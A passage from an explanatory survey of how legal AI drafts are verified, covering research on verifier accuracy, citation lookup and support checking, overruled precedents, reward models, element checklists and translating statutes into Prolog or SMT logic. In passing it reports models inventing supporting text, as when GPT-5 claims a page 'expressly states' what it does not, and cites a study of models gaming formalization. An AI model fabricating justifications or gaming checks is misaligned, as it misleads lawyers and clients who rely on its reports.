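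*LiveBench* (2024), which presents a collection of tests for language models, examined whether a model can grade a hard problem that it can't solve. Models judging difficult mathematics and logic puzzles made too many errors to be useful as judges. This result fits the view that judging depends on solving but doesn't establish it, since the judges might also have failed on problems they could solve.

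Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, compared the two abilities problem by problem. GPT-4 and GPT-5 attempted 800 mathematics problems and, in a separate task, identified the earliest wrong step in someone else's solution or answered that there was none. Their assessments were 34 to 46 percentage points more accurate on problems they had solved correctly than on problems they had got wrong.

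This seems to be strong evidence that judging depends on solving, but the comparison doesn't control for whether the solution under review was right. The models recognised 73% to 97% of correct solutions but found the earliest error in only 5% to 10% of faulty ones. Solutions to easy problems are probably correct more often, and the models are more likely to solve those problems themselves. A judge that nearly always approved would then look better on the problems it had solved, even if solving them hadn't helped it judge.

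Some of the other figures also look doubtful. GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the harder problems, which is surprisingly low for that model. The benchmark counts steps from zero, and in one example GPT-4 described the error that the human annotator had marked but gave a step number one too high. If the models often counted from one, the detection rates are tiny partly because the models found errors but gave the wrong step numbers.

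Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, did control for the answer under review. They had 11 models answer questions and also judge answers from three weaker models. For each question they recorded whether the judge could solve it (G), whether the judge's verdict was right (J), and whether the answer under review was correct (A). They then calculated the partial correlation, which removes the linear influence of A:

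r(G,J | A) = (r_GJ − r_GA · r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

A value of zero would mean that, once A is held fixed, solving a question has no linear relationship with judging it. In the main results, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and test, and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the other eight. Some of the low values mean little, because the judges solved nearly all the school mathematics problems, so there were few failures to compare. But on MMLU Pro, a broad exam from which Lin and colleagues drew 1,400 questions, the correlation was between 0.13 and 0.29 for all 11 judges.

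Those values are positive, so solving a question goes with judging it better, but only slightly. Most judges also leaned towards approval. Averaged across the tests, each judge overstated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. A developer who picks the best solver as a verifier may therefore still get a lenient one.

Lin and colleagues made the link between solving and judging much stronger by giving each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. On MMLU Pro, the reference improved judging only for models that answered more than half the questions correctly. A judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct answer because the two don't match. In a legal pipeline, a verifier that solves the question first and then compares the draft with its own solution might catch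 more errors, but any mistakes in its solution would carry over into the check.

Training experiments give another reason to doubt that solving and judging are wholly separate abilities. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compared models trained only to produce answers with models trained only to judge their own solutions. On six tests, the models trained to judge became about as good at solving as the others, and sometimes better. Training on one task probably wouldn't improve the other this much if the two abilities shared nothing. Together with the weak correlations, this suggests that the abilities overlap, but that a model can do one well on a question and still fail at the other.

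### Different gaps for different tasks

Checking an answer can be easier than finding one in principle without being easier for a particular model. Song and colleagues tested this with small sudoku puzzles, where a checker only has to confirm that no number repeats in a row, column or block. Most of the models gained nothing from filtering their own solutions. The largest did gain, and one with 72 billion parameters went from about 9% accuracy to about 26%. On trivia questions, filtering raised the reported models' accuracy by less than one point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows such a fact or doesn't, so a second look adds little.

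They also paired different generators and verifiers. The gap grew with a more capable verifier and shrank with a more capable generator, whose errors were harder to detect. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the pattern suggests that upgrading the generator in a pipeline while keeping the old verifier may make errors harder to catch.

Davidson and colleagues found a much larger gap on facts, as in the basketball example. The two results may be compatible, because the wrong answers had different sources. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, so the wrong ones were answers the model already found plausible. In the basketball test, the researchers supplied the wrong scores. If that explains the difference, a legal verifier may be better at catching a client's false statement than one that the same model wrote.

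Davidson and colleagues also trained eight smaller models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. After the researchers trained them on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. A legal verifier that relies on memory could likewise accept both the old and amended versions of Article 9. The researchers did not test whether supplying the current text would prevent this.

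*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several types of medical reasoning within one pipeline. Models had to decide whether a clinical description supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. One agent identified the type of reasoning, another solved the problem, a verifier checked the solution, and a fourth agent revised it if necessary. The experiment tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on 20 items for each type of reasoning.

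Reported verifier accuracy ranged from 60% to 98% on claims about cause and effect, but only from 16% to 49% on problems that combined several conditions. One of those problems involved giving an elderly patient a cancer drug at almost five times the standard daily dose, for 14 days instead of five. The drug suits the disease, so a reader who checks only that will miss the danger. A lawyer who read only Article 9 would make a similar mistake about the father's car.

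The results reported by Jullien and colleagues don't support their conclusion that models recognise invalid reasoning more reliably than they produce valid reasoning. For every model and type of reasoning, the verifier's reported accuracy is identical to the solver's accuracy before revision. A verifier that accepted every answer would get the same scores. But the pipeline revised some answers, so the verifier probably didn't accept everything, and the published figures may contain an error. The verifier seems more accurate only when compared with the solver's revised answers, and revision sometimes made those worse. In one setup, it cut DeepSeek R1's accuracy on clinical risk from 100% to 50%. The experiment gives good reason to test each type of legal reasoning separately, but it doesn't show that verifying is easier than solving for any of them.

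### Which kinds of separation hold for law

The tax experiment shows that a model's behaviour can change with the task. All six models abstained on more of the contradictory cases once a checking call could override their answers, and the increase was large for the four accurate solvers. This justifies trying a consistency check on a client's facts before a pipeline answers, at least where the description of the facts is short and the conflicts are explicit.

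Calculating a tax bill and spotting a conflict between two sentences are different problems, so the difference between the two scores isn't a generation-verification gap and doesn't show that models judge legal conclusions better than they produce them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) comes closer to testing how well models judge legal answers. It gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and another model's grades diverged substantially from the human examiners' grades. That is a reason to distrust the automatic grader, but showing a gap would also require the grader's own answers to the same questions.

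It also remains unclear whether a model's ability to judge answers to a legal question depends on its ability to solve that question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini caught equal shares of the contradictions despite very different solving scores, but this compares the models' overall results rather than individual questions, and it covers only the checking of facts. Studies of Japanese bar exam questions and of reward models for legal answers do test judgments of conclusions. To measure the dependence, researchers would need to have a model answer a set of legal questions and then judge other answers to the same questions, including subtly faulty ones. They would also need to analyze its verdicts on sound and faulty answers separately, because otherwise a model that accepts most answers could appear knowledgeable.

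## Checking citations and claims against their sources

Checking a draft against its sources means splitting it into claims, looking up each citation, comparing quotations with the originals, deciding whether the cited passage supports the claim, and looking for later decisions or amendments that undermine it. Ordinary code can do most of the looking up and comparing, but deciding what a citation is meant to support, and whether it does, takes judgment.

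### Splitting the draft into claims

A US case citation contains several checkable details. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) give the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The name identifies the parties, and "997 F.2d 762" gives the volume, the series of law reports and the page where the decision begins. The second page number, 767, is the pincite, the page where the support appears. The brackets contain the court and the year.

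Code can extract the parts of a citation because the format is regular. Finding the claim attached to the citation is harder, because the claim may run over several sentences or share a sentence with other citations. Some citations don't support a claim and only record what happened earlier in a case or point to a contrary decision. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) used a language model to pick out the citations offered as direct support, about 70% of the total. The model's choices only imperfectly matched those of legal analysts, so this step introduces errors of its own.

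If the pipeline misses a claim at this step, no later step will check it. An agent that Liu and colleagues built with GPT-5 sometimes stopped before checking every citation or overlooked text attached to a citation. These lapses and badly formatted output accounted for almost a third of the errors it missed.

### Looking up the citation

CourtListener is a free database of US court decisions run by Free Law Project. Programs can send text to its *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, which extracts the case citations and looks them up among about 18.1 million, up from nearly ten million when Free Law Project (2024) launched it. People who don't write software can check one citation at a time on a web page, or connect CourtListener to an AI assistant, as Hicks explains.

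The lookup finds no case for "1 U.S. 200", although the citation has the right form. "33 Umbrella 422" fails earlier because no series of law reports has that name. "1 H. 150" is ambiguous because "H." can stand for three different series, two of which have a case on that page. The service doesn't cover statutes, journal articles or short forms such as "id.", which refers back to the previous citation.

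A citation can also pair a real reporter number with the wrong case name. One model cited 995 F.2d 348 as *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but that number belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Code can compare the names too, as long as it tolerates small errors. For example, one of the human-written briefs that Liu and colleagues examined cites *Plyler v. Doe* as "Plyer v. Doe".

They also gave eight versions of ChatGPT 92 requests for legal documents. About 6.6% of the citations from GPT-5.1, the newest version tested, led to no real case or to a case with a different name. The rate was 1.2% for the best version of the older GPT-4o, so citations still need to be looked up when the generator is newer.

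Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, a tool that extracts the case citations from a document, then checks that each is authentic and supports the document's content. It uses IBM's Mellea framework, which lets developers write rules for a model's output as ordinary code and retries until the output meets them. The students who built Mellea-LRC tested it on 26 court filings that contained false citations. It can process a document in about eight minutes. The university gives no detection or false alarm rate, so the announcement shows that the check is practical but not how well it works.

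### Comparing quotations

If the pipeline has the decision's full text, code can search it for the quoted words. The search has to allow for brackets, omissions and trivial differences such as "factchecking" for "fact checking". It is then a better first test than asking a model, because models sometimes report words that aren't there.

In one of Verma's examples, a brief quotes a court as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the pincite to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that doesn't appear on that page. In 92% of the wrong-page citations with quotations that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were missing from the cited page. A simple text search would have flagged those citations.

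Checking a pincite, the specific page a citation points to, requires a copy of the decision with page numbers, which free databases often lack. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, about a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. This helps explain why the GPT-5 agent caught 95% of altered quotations but only 53% of wrong pincites. It also caught every non-existent citation, but these were easy to catch because the researchers had invented the names of the law reports as well as the numbers.

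### Deciding whether the passage supports the claim

Verma tested this step on about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from lawyers' briefs. Verma left some citations unchanged, substituted a different case in others, and changed only the page in the rest. Fourteen model configurations then read each claim and the cited text and judged whether the citation was "on point".

The models caught 93% to 100% of the substitutions from unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. A different page of the same case usually discusses the same dispute and often the same statute, and the models tended to treat that overlap as support. For about two thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 wrote in its explanation that the page "expressly states" something it doesn't, which would mislead a lawyer who read only the explanation.

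Some of these misses may be errors in the test, since a neighbouring page can also support the same claim. Three legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with the test's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words and to reject pages that were merely on the same topic. Every model caught more wrong pages but also raised more false alarms. On court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's detection rate rose from 59% to 78%, and its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 36%. Verma concludes that the instructions made models more suspicious of everything rather than more discerning. That conclusion doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.6, whose detection rate rose from 37% to 52% while its false alarm rate rose only from 4% to 5%.

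### PARCEL

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the whole decision instead of one page. Their test set, PARCEL, contains 3,396 claims about 2024 and 2025 decisions of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Each claim imitates an explanatory parenthetical, the note that lawyers put in brackets after a citation to explain what the case shows, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense".

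A model has to give each claim one of three labels. "Supported" means that the decision contains enough evidence for the claim, "Refuted" means that the decision contradicts it, and "Not Found" means that the decision doesn't settle the matter. A lawyer shouldn't cite the decision for a "Refuted" or "Not Found" claim, even though a "Not Found" claim may be true.

Demir and Canbaz collected real parentheticals from 85 briefs and kept 180 that required some legal reasoning. They used these as examples for a language model, which wrote 849 supported claims about 85 decisions. The model then turned the supported claims into false or unsupported ones, using the full text of each decision so that the wording would still fit the case.

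It produced refuted claims in four ways:

- replacing a name with another from the same decision
- reversing the outcome, for example from "affirmed" to "reversed"
- changing a condition, for example from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of"
- attributing the majority's holding to a dissenting judge, or the reverse.

It produced unsupported claims by adding a precedent the decision never mentions, an argument the court never discussed, or a plausible detail such as the length of a sentence. The finished set has twice as many refuted claims as supported or unsupported ones.

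Seven models labelled the claims without any training examples. The two right-hand columns below show how often they labelled a bad claim "Supported".

| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims passed | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
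| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| All seven | | 4.3% | 15.4% |

Every model passed unsupported claims more often than contradicted ones. A model can catch a contradiction by finding one sentence in the decision, but it has to consider the whole decision to establish that support is missing. Llama 3.3, the weakest model, inflates the average, however. The other six passed about 9.9% of unsupported claims and 4.3% of contradicted ones, and the difference almost disappears for Gemini 3 Flash.

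Overall, the hardest unsupported claims to label were those that added a precedent the decision doesn't mention. Llama 3.3 labelled only 24% of them correctly, against 95% for Gemini 3 Flash. Code could do this check instead by searching the decision for the precedent's name. It would help less with a holding attributed to the wrong judge, because the words appear in the decision and a model has to work out whose opinion they belong to. Two of the seven models labelled only 77% of those claims correctly.

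Some errors occurred because models used legal knowledge from outside the source. One unsupported claim described a case as an "appeal from a criminal conviction involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law but doesn't state what that section prohibits. The section does prohibit leaving the scene of such an accident, and models with this background knowledge often labelled the claim "Supported", although the task was to judge it from the decision alone.

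A model that fills gaps from memory will do so even when its memory is wrong or out of date. That risk remains even if, as a lawyer might reasonably argue, this claim is accurate and the draft only needs to cite the statute as well.

PARCEL's claims are synthetic, so the error rates may not carry over to mistakes that lawyers or legal AI systems make in practice. Demir and Canbaz describe no systematic review of the labels by lawyers. Gemini 3 Flash, the top-ranked model, also extracted the parentheticals from the briefs and apparently wrote the claims, which may have given it an advantage. Still, the models often failed on different claims, which is a reason to try combining verifiers. At least three of the seven models mislabelled each of 290 claims, but only eight claims were mislabelled by all seven.

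### Looking for later treatment

A decision can fully support a claim but no longer be good law. US lawyers usually check for this with commercial citators, which *Validate Your Authority* (2026) describes as "not infallible". Free Law Project is building a free citator. Hicks reports that the project is testing it against a collection of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped build.

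Code can read a citator's entry, but a person or model first has to read the later decision and classify how it treated the earlier case. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. They gave each model the later decision and asked whether it overruled the earlier case. In every pair a majority had explicitly done so, so the correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 answered yes for 75% of the pairs and no for most of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes for only 42%, but it usually answered "unknown" for the rest, which would let a gate refer those cases to a person.

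The correct answer to that question was always yes, so the test cannot measure the false alarm rate. It also left out the search for the later decision, which a real pipeline must do first. Older cases were harder. When GPT-5 had to name the overruled case, it succeeded for 82% of the pairs decided since 1954 but 35% of those decided before 1882, though the older group had only 17 pairs.

### Advice or a veto

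Developers who combine these steps have to decide how much power to give the verifier. *LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for Chinese law whose verifier advises it. The surrounding program automatically runs a module called DeepVerifier whenever the agent retrieves something. One of the module's tools fetches the official text of a cited article from a database, so the agent can't rely on an article it has invented or misremembered. Other tools use a language model to check whether the article fits the facts and whether the agent is following the required procedure. The agent receives the results and decides whether to continue, revise its reasoning or search again.

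Yang and colleagues illustrate the need for both kinds of check with the example of a man who has paid child support and learns that he isn't the father. A model without the verifier correctly tells him that he can reclaim the money, but cites Article 985 of China's Civil Code instead of Article 122. A database would confirm that Article 985 exists and that the model quoted it correctly. Only checking the article against the facts of the case could expose the mistake. That check uses the same underlying model as the agent, with separate instructions, so both may make the same mistakes.

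LawThinker performed best on most measures across 508 simulated consultations, drafting tasks and trials, but its largest gains had little to do with citations. It scored 81 for the format of defence documents, compared with 31 for the same model working alone. For citing the right law in criminal trials, it scored 40, compared with 34 for the model alone and 39.5 for Search-o1, an agent that could search the same sources but had no DeepVerifier. Removing DeepVerifier lowered performance in all six types of task. Yang and colleagues don't report how many bad retrievals DeepVerifier caught or how many good ones it rejected.

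Bose (2026), in *Falkor-IRAC*, gives the verifier a veto. The system stores Indian judgments as a graph, a network of cases, statutes, issues and rules joined by relationships such as "cites" and "overrules". For a claim c and a graph G, Bose defines validity as

Valid(c) = 1 if and only if G contains a path that supports c

When the generator proposes an answer, the verifier checks the graph for any later case that overruled a cited case and any unresolved conflict between citations. It also checks whether cited statutes have been repealed. If a citation is missing or out of date, the generator gets two chances to revise before the system abstains. If two authorities conflict, the system releases the answer with a warning.

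The verifier in the worked example checks less than the definition covers. A litigant asks whether he can apply for bail again after a lower court has refused it. The verifier confirms that the cited Supreme Court case is in the graph, that no later case there overruled it, and that section 439 of the Code of Criminal Procedure is still in force. None of these queries tests whether the case supports the advice, so a real case cited for the wrong point could pass with the system's highest confidence score.

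The section's status in the graph was also out of date, so the verifier applied its rule correctly to inaccurate data. India replaced that Code in July 2024, although the old one still governs some proceedings that were pending then.

### How missing records become false alarms

A veto treats a citation missing from the database as if it were false. Bose states that validity holds only relative to the judgments in the graph, but when the verifier can't find a case, it returns "Citations not found in graph. Possible hallucination." The tested graph held 51 judgments, so citing almost any genuine Indian precedent would have triggered that message.

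The test couldn't reveal this problem because all eight real cases in it were already in the graph. The verifier accepted those eight and rejected two invented ones. Bose also ran ten full questions. Seven timed out on an ordinary computer, and only one of the other three produced citations to check.

Much larger databases have gaps too. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from briefs that lawyers filed in US federal appeals courts before 2022, when AI-written filings were unlikely. CourtListener's lookup failed to find 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of the missing citations used the private numbering of the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis, so CourtListener may hold some of the decisions under other numbers.

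A 10% gap matters far more when one missing citation blocks a whole draft. If missing citations were spread randomly across drafts, a strict veto would block about 42% of drafts with five genuine citations and 88% of those with twenty. The true shares would probably be lower, because hard-to-find citations tend to cluster in certain briefs, but still high enough that few lawyers would keep using the tool.

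Language models can make the same mistake without a formal veto. The test by Liu and colleagues included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, flagged about 11%. The better agents checked other sources before deciding. When GPT-5 couldn't find *Walters v. Benedict College* under its Westlaw number, it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case, and accepted the citation.

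That wider search prevents false alarms but weakens the check. Court documents online now contain many invented citations, so finding a citation elsewhere doesn't prove the case exists. Claude Code often searched for the decision by its content, which can confirm the case is real but doesn't check the citation number.

A strict veto makes more sense when the database is nearly complete. A verifier with the full Japanese Civil Code can safely reject a citation to the nonexistent "Article 9-2". In Canada, the free database CanLII has generally complete coverage of court decisions since 2001, so the absence of a recent case is strong evidence that the citation was invented. For US cases, a gate should treat "not found" as a separate result and send the citation to a wider search or to a person with access to the commercial databases.

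## Checking how rules are applied to facts

A draft can cite the right legal rule, quote it accurately and still apply it wrongly. To catch that mistake, a verifier has to check whether the facts meet the rule's conditions. Developers have tried training a model to score the reasoning, asking a separate question about each condition, and translating the rule into a program that computes the answer.

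### How reward models score reasoning

A reward model is a model that developers have trained to give a numerical score to an answer or a reasoning step. Training often uses pairs of answers to one question, with a label for the better answer. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, trained reward models for Chinese law by minimising

L = −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

where x is the question, y⁺ the better answer, y⁻ the worse one and R the score. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% probability that the higher-scoring answer is the better one, and a lead of three points to 95%.

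The reward model learns whatever separates the better answers from the worse ones in its training pairs, which may not be how well they apply the law. If the better answers also sound more like judgments, the model may give higher scores for that style. Cai and colleagues score style separately, by comparing features such as sentence length and the frequency of conjunctions with those of real Chinese judgments. An answer could score well on style and still apply the wrong article.

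An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete answer, while a process reward model scores each step. Lawyers would need a long time to label the thousands of steps used to train a process reward model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an automatic alternative from mathematics called Math-Shepherd. A model completes the solution several times from a step, and the step's label is the share of completions that reach the known answer. If six of eight completions succeed, the step gets 0.75. The method is less reliable for yes-or-no legal questions, because a completion that builds on a legal mistake can easily reach the right answer by luck.

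### Choosing among several answers

Developers often use reward models to choose among several attempts at a question. In best-of-N selection, a reward model scores N complete answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The natural comparison is majority voting, which needs no verifier. The generator answers the question, say, 16 times, and the system returns the most common answer.

Guided tree search uses a process reward model while the generator is still writing. The system starts several separate solutions. For each one, the generator proposes a few next steps, the reward model scores them, and the search continues from the best. The system returns the finished solution whose steps have the best combined score.

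Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, compared these methods in *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025). They generated answers with three of Meta's Llama models, which had 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They tried seven reward models, including two that Thomson Reuters had trained partly on US and British legal data. All five tests were multiple choice.

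The table gives results for the largest generator with 16 attempts per question. Best-of-N used the company's larger legal reward model, and the tree search used a process reward model trained on mathematics. Each figure is the relative change in accuracy compared with majority voting.

| Test | Options | Best-of-N | Guided tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLIEE, legal entailment | 2 | −1.4% | −2.7% |
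| US bar exam | 4 | +0.6% | −4.8% |
| LEXam, law school exams | 4 | −1.3% | −0.5% |
| SuperGPQA, law questions | 8 | −2.1% | −4.7% |
| LEXam with more options | 32 | +10.2% | +12.4% |

The tree search figure for the bar exam is calculated from the reported average across the five tests. Only the 32-option test shows a clear benefit. Without it, the average change would be about −1% for best-of-N and −3% for the tree search.

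Even the large gains are modest in absolute terms. In tuning runs on the 32-option test, guided search with the same generator got only 19% to 23% of the questions right. At 20% accuracy, a relative gain of 12.4% is about two percentage points.

Verification also helped less as the generator improved. Best-of-N with the larger legal reward model gained 4.5% over voting for the smallest generator, 2.2% for the middle one and 1.2% for the largest. All three generators date from 2024, so the benefit for current models could be smaller, though these results can't confirm that.

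### Why the number of options matters

A verifier changes the outcome only when it overrides the majority vote, so it improves accuracy only if its overrides are right more often than the votes they replace. Suppose a model is asked 16 times whether the guardian can cancel the groceries, and it answers "no" 12 times and "yes" four times. If the model is usually right when its answers agree this often, a verifier that picks "yes" will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

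With 32 options, the same 16 attempts may scatter so widely that the winning answer gets only four votes. Such a vote is weak evidence, so overriding it risks little. There is also more to gain, because voting often misses a right answer that a good reward model could find among the attempts. A generator that picks the right option 17% of the time, independently on each attempt, will produce it at least once in 16 attempts about 95% of the time. Real attempts by one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so 95% is optimistic.

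The 32-option test was also very hard, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the number of options. Romano and colleagues suggest that verifiers may help more as the range of possible answers grows, but they didn't test open-ended questions. A legal memo has no list of options, so a system would have to identify which memos reach the same conclusion before it could count votes.

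Cai and colleagues tested newer reward models by having them choose among answers from five small language models. On a set of criminal and civil law tasks, the average candidate scored 49.6%. The answers chosen by their specialised legal reward model scored 66.3%, and those chosen by a general-purpose one scored 68.0%. Romano and colleagues found an advantage for legal training, but mainly in a 70-billion-parameter model, while Cai and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models. Cai and colleagues compared their models with random choice, not with voting, which is harder to beat.

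Neither experiment tested a gate that blocks bad answers, since best-of-N returns an answer even when all 16 attempts are wrong. To build one, a developer would have to set a minimum score and measure how many faulty answers still exceed it.

### Checking one element at a time

Lawyers commonly split an offence into elements, all of which must be present. *LegalGraphRAG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline for Chinese criminal cases that works the same way. A Researcher agent retrieves similar cases and possibly relevant articles, an Auditor checks whether each article applies, and an Adjudicator names the charges from the articles that remain.

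The Auditor uses a checklist that the system generated in advance from the article's text. For fraud, the questions are whether the defendant invented facts or concealed the truth, whether the victim was mistaken as a result, and whether the victim disposed of property because of that mistake. The model receives one question at a time, together with the article, any official interpretations and the facts, and answers true or false. A further call uses all the results to determine whether the article applies. If it doesn't, the system deletes the article along with its linked cases and charges.

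Suppose a man tells a shop assistant that someone is towing her car, then takes a phone from the counter when she runs outside. He lied and she believed him, but fraud also requires that she hand over the phone, and she didn't. The fraud article therefore doesn't apply, which leaves theft. A model asked only whether the fraud article was relevant might well keep it, because the lie is central to what happened.

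The method depends on a complete checklist. Article 266, the fraud article, also requires the sum to be relatively large, which none of the three published questions covers, though the published example may be partial. Splitting the rule also doesn't settle what counts as "relatively large". The Auditor can't check an article that the Researcher never retrieves. A wrong "false" is also hard to undo, because the Adjudicator never sees the deleted article.

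To measure the Auditor's contribution, Chen and colleagues removed it and reran the pipeline with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 568 cases chosen to include many with rare or multiple charges. The share of cases with exactly the right charges fell from 40.9% to 37.5%, a difference of about 19 cases, some of which could be due to chance. They don't report how often the Auditor deleted an article that applied or kept one that didn't.

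Another of their experiments suggests how much such a filter could help. A model given only the correct articles named the right charges in 42.8% of cases, and adding six similar but inapplicable articles cut that to 29.8%. Filtering is clearly worthwhile, but even with only the correct articles, the model got the charges wrong in more than half the cases. The Auditor can't catch those errors because it finishes before the Adjudicator applies the articles, and nothing checks the final charges. The full pipeline took 46 seconds per case, compared with 6 and 11 seconds for two competing systems.

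### Checking and correcting each step

*LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts whether a court upheld or rejected a plaintiff's claim and checks its own reasoning along the way. The system first lists the points in dispute and then reasons in steps, while a process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1. If a score falls below 0.5, the system classifies the error as one of eight types and applies a matching correction. For example, it retrieves statutes and precedents to correct a misapplied legal principle, and runs a Python script to recalculate a wrong compensation figure.

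In one Hong Kong case, a woman slipped in an underground station and sued the operator. The system first treated the operator as strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault and regardless of any precautions it had taken. It then retrieved the Occupiers Liability Ordinance, which requires only reasonable care, and revised its analysis. The operator had arranged regular inspections, put up warning signs and had the floor cleaned half an hour earlier, so the claim failed.

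The researchers trained the verifier on LegalHK, a dataset of 58,130 Hong Kong cases selected from 185,495. They labelled the reasoning steps automatically. GPT-4, with access to the court's reasoning and decision, gave each step one score for correctness and another for whether it advanced the argument. A third score, calculated as in Math-Shepherd, was the share of completions from that step that matched the court's decision. The step's label was the lowest of the three scores. A step with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.33 therefore counts as faulty, although its average of 0.61 would have passed.

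The next table shows how often different versions agreed with the Hong Kong courts. All versions used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters as the reasoner.

| Version | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning without verification or correction | 74.5% |
| Best of 10 attempts, chosen by a legal process verifier | 76.8% |
| Correction, with a prompted language model as verifier | 78.1% |
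| Correction, with a general LLM judge as verifier | 78.4% |
| Correction, with the trained legal verifier | 80.3% |

Correcting a faulty step worked better than choosing among ten finished attempts. About two thirds of the improvement from correction didn't require a specially trained verifier. Some of the improvement may come from the additional statutes and precedents that correction gives the model, rather than from verification. Agreement fell to 77.2% without the correction for misapplied principles, which retrieves this material. Retrieving the same law for every step, whatever its score, would test the verifier more fairly, but Shi and colleagues didn't do this.

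The trained verifier was right 85.7% of the time on 160 steps that people had labelled. That figure doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms.

The 80.3% is probably too optimistic for new disputes. To ensure the facts were sufficient to reach the court's decision, the researchers had GPT-4 add to them from the judgment, including the court's reasoning. GPT-4 and human reviewers then looked for facts that revealed the result. Even so, a judge's account of the facts already omits much of the irrelevant detail that a client's first message would include.

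### Translating a rule into a program

A program can take over part of the reasoning. Prolog is a programming language in which a developer writes facts and rules, and a solver works out what follows from them. Article 9 and the groceries might look like this:

```
can_cancel(Guardian, Purchase) :-
    guardian_of(Guardian, Ward),
    bought(Ward, Purchase),
    \+ daily_necessity(Purchase).

guardian_of(daughter, father).
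bought(father, groceries).
daily_necessity(groceries).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", the commas mean "and", and `\+` means "it cannot be shown that". The rule lets a guardian cancel a ward's purchase unless the program can show that the purchase is a daily necessity. Adding a fact can withdraw an earlier answer, so this approach handles defeasible conclusions well. The solver returns "no" for the query whether the daughter can cancel the groceries.

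Small changes to the program produce wrong legal answers:

| Program | Question | Solver's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Can she cancel the groceries? | No | No |
| Without the line for the exception | Can she cancel the groceries? | Yes | No |
| With `daily_necessity(food)` instead of `groceries` | Can she cancel the groceries? | Yes | No |
| With `bought(father, car)` added, but no rule for Article 21 | Can she cancel the car he got by deceiving the dealer? | Yes | No |

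The solver makes no mistake in any row. If R′ is the translated rules, F′ the translated facts and c the conclusion, it guarantees only that

R′ ∪ F′ ⊨ c

which means that c follows from R′ and F′ together. Whether R′ matches the law and F′ matches the case is a separate question that the solver never considers.

Some systems use an SMT solver, which looks for values that make a set of statements true together. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains how to use one for proofs. To prove that the daughter can't cancel, a program adds the statement that she can. If no values make all the statements true, the proof is complete. The proof applies only to the translated statute, and a language model may translate the same statute differently on another run.

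Translating legal rules into code is hard partly because legal wording leaves out structure that a program needs. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn et al., 2026) addresses this for traffic rules by having a model identify who does what, fill in the implied scene and map out the logic before it writes any Prolog. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classifies possible errors, including reversed conditions, omitted statements and fabricated ones. For example, reversing the exception in Article 9 would treat every purchase that can't be cancelled as a daily necessity.

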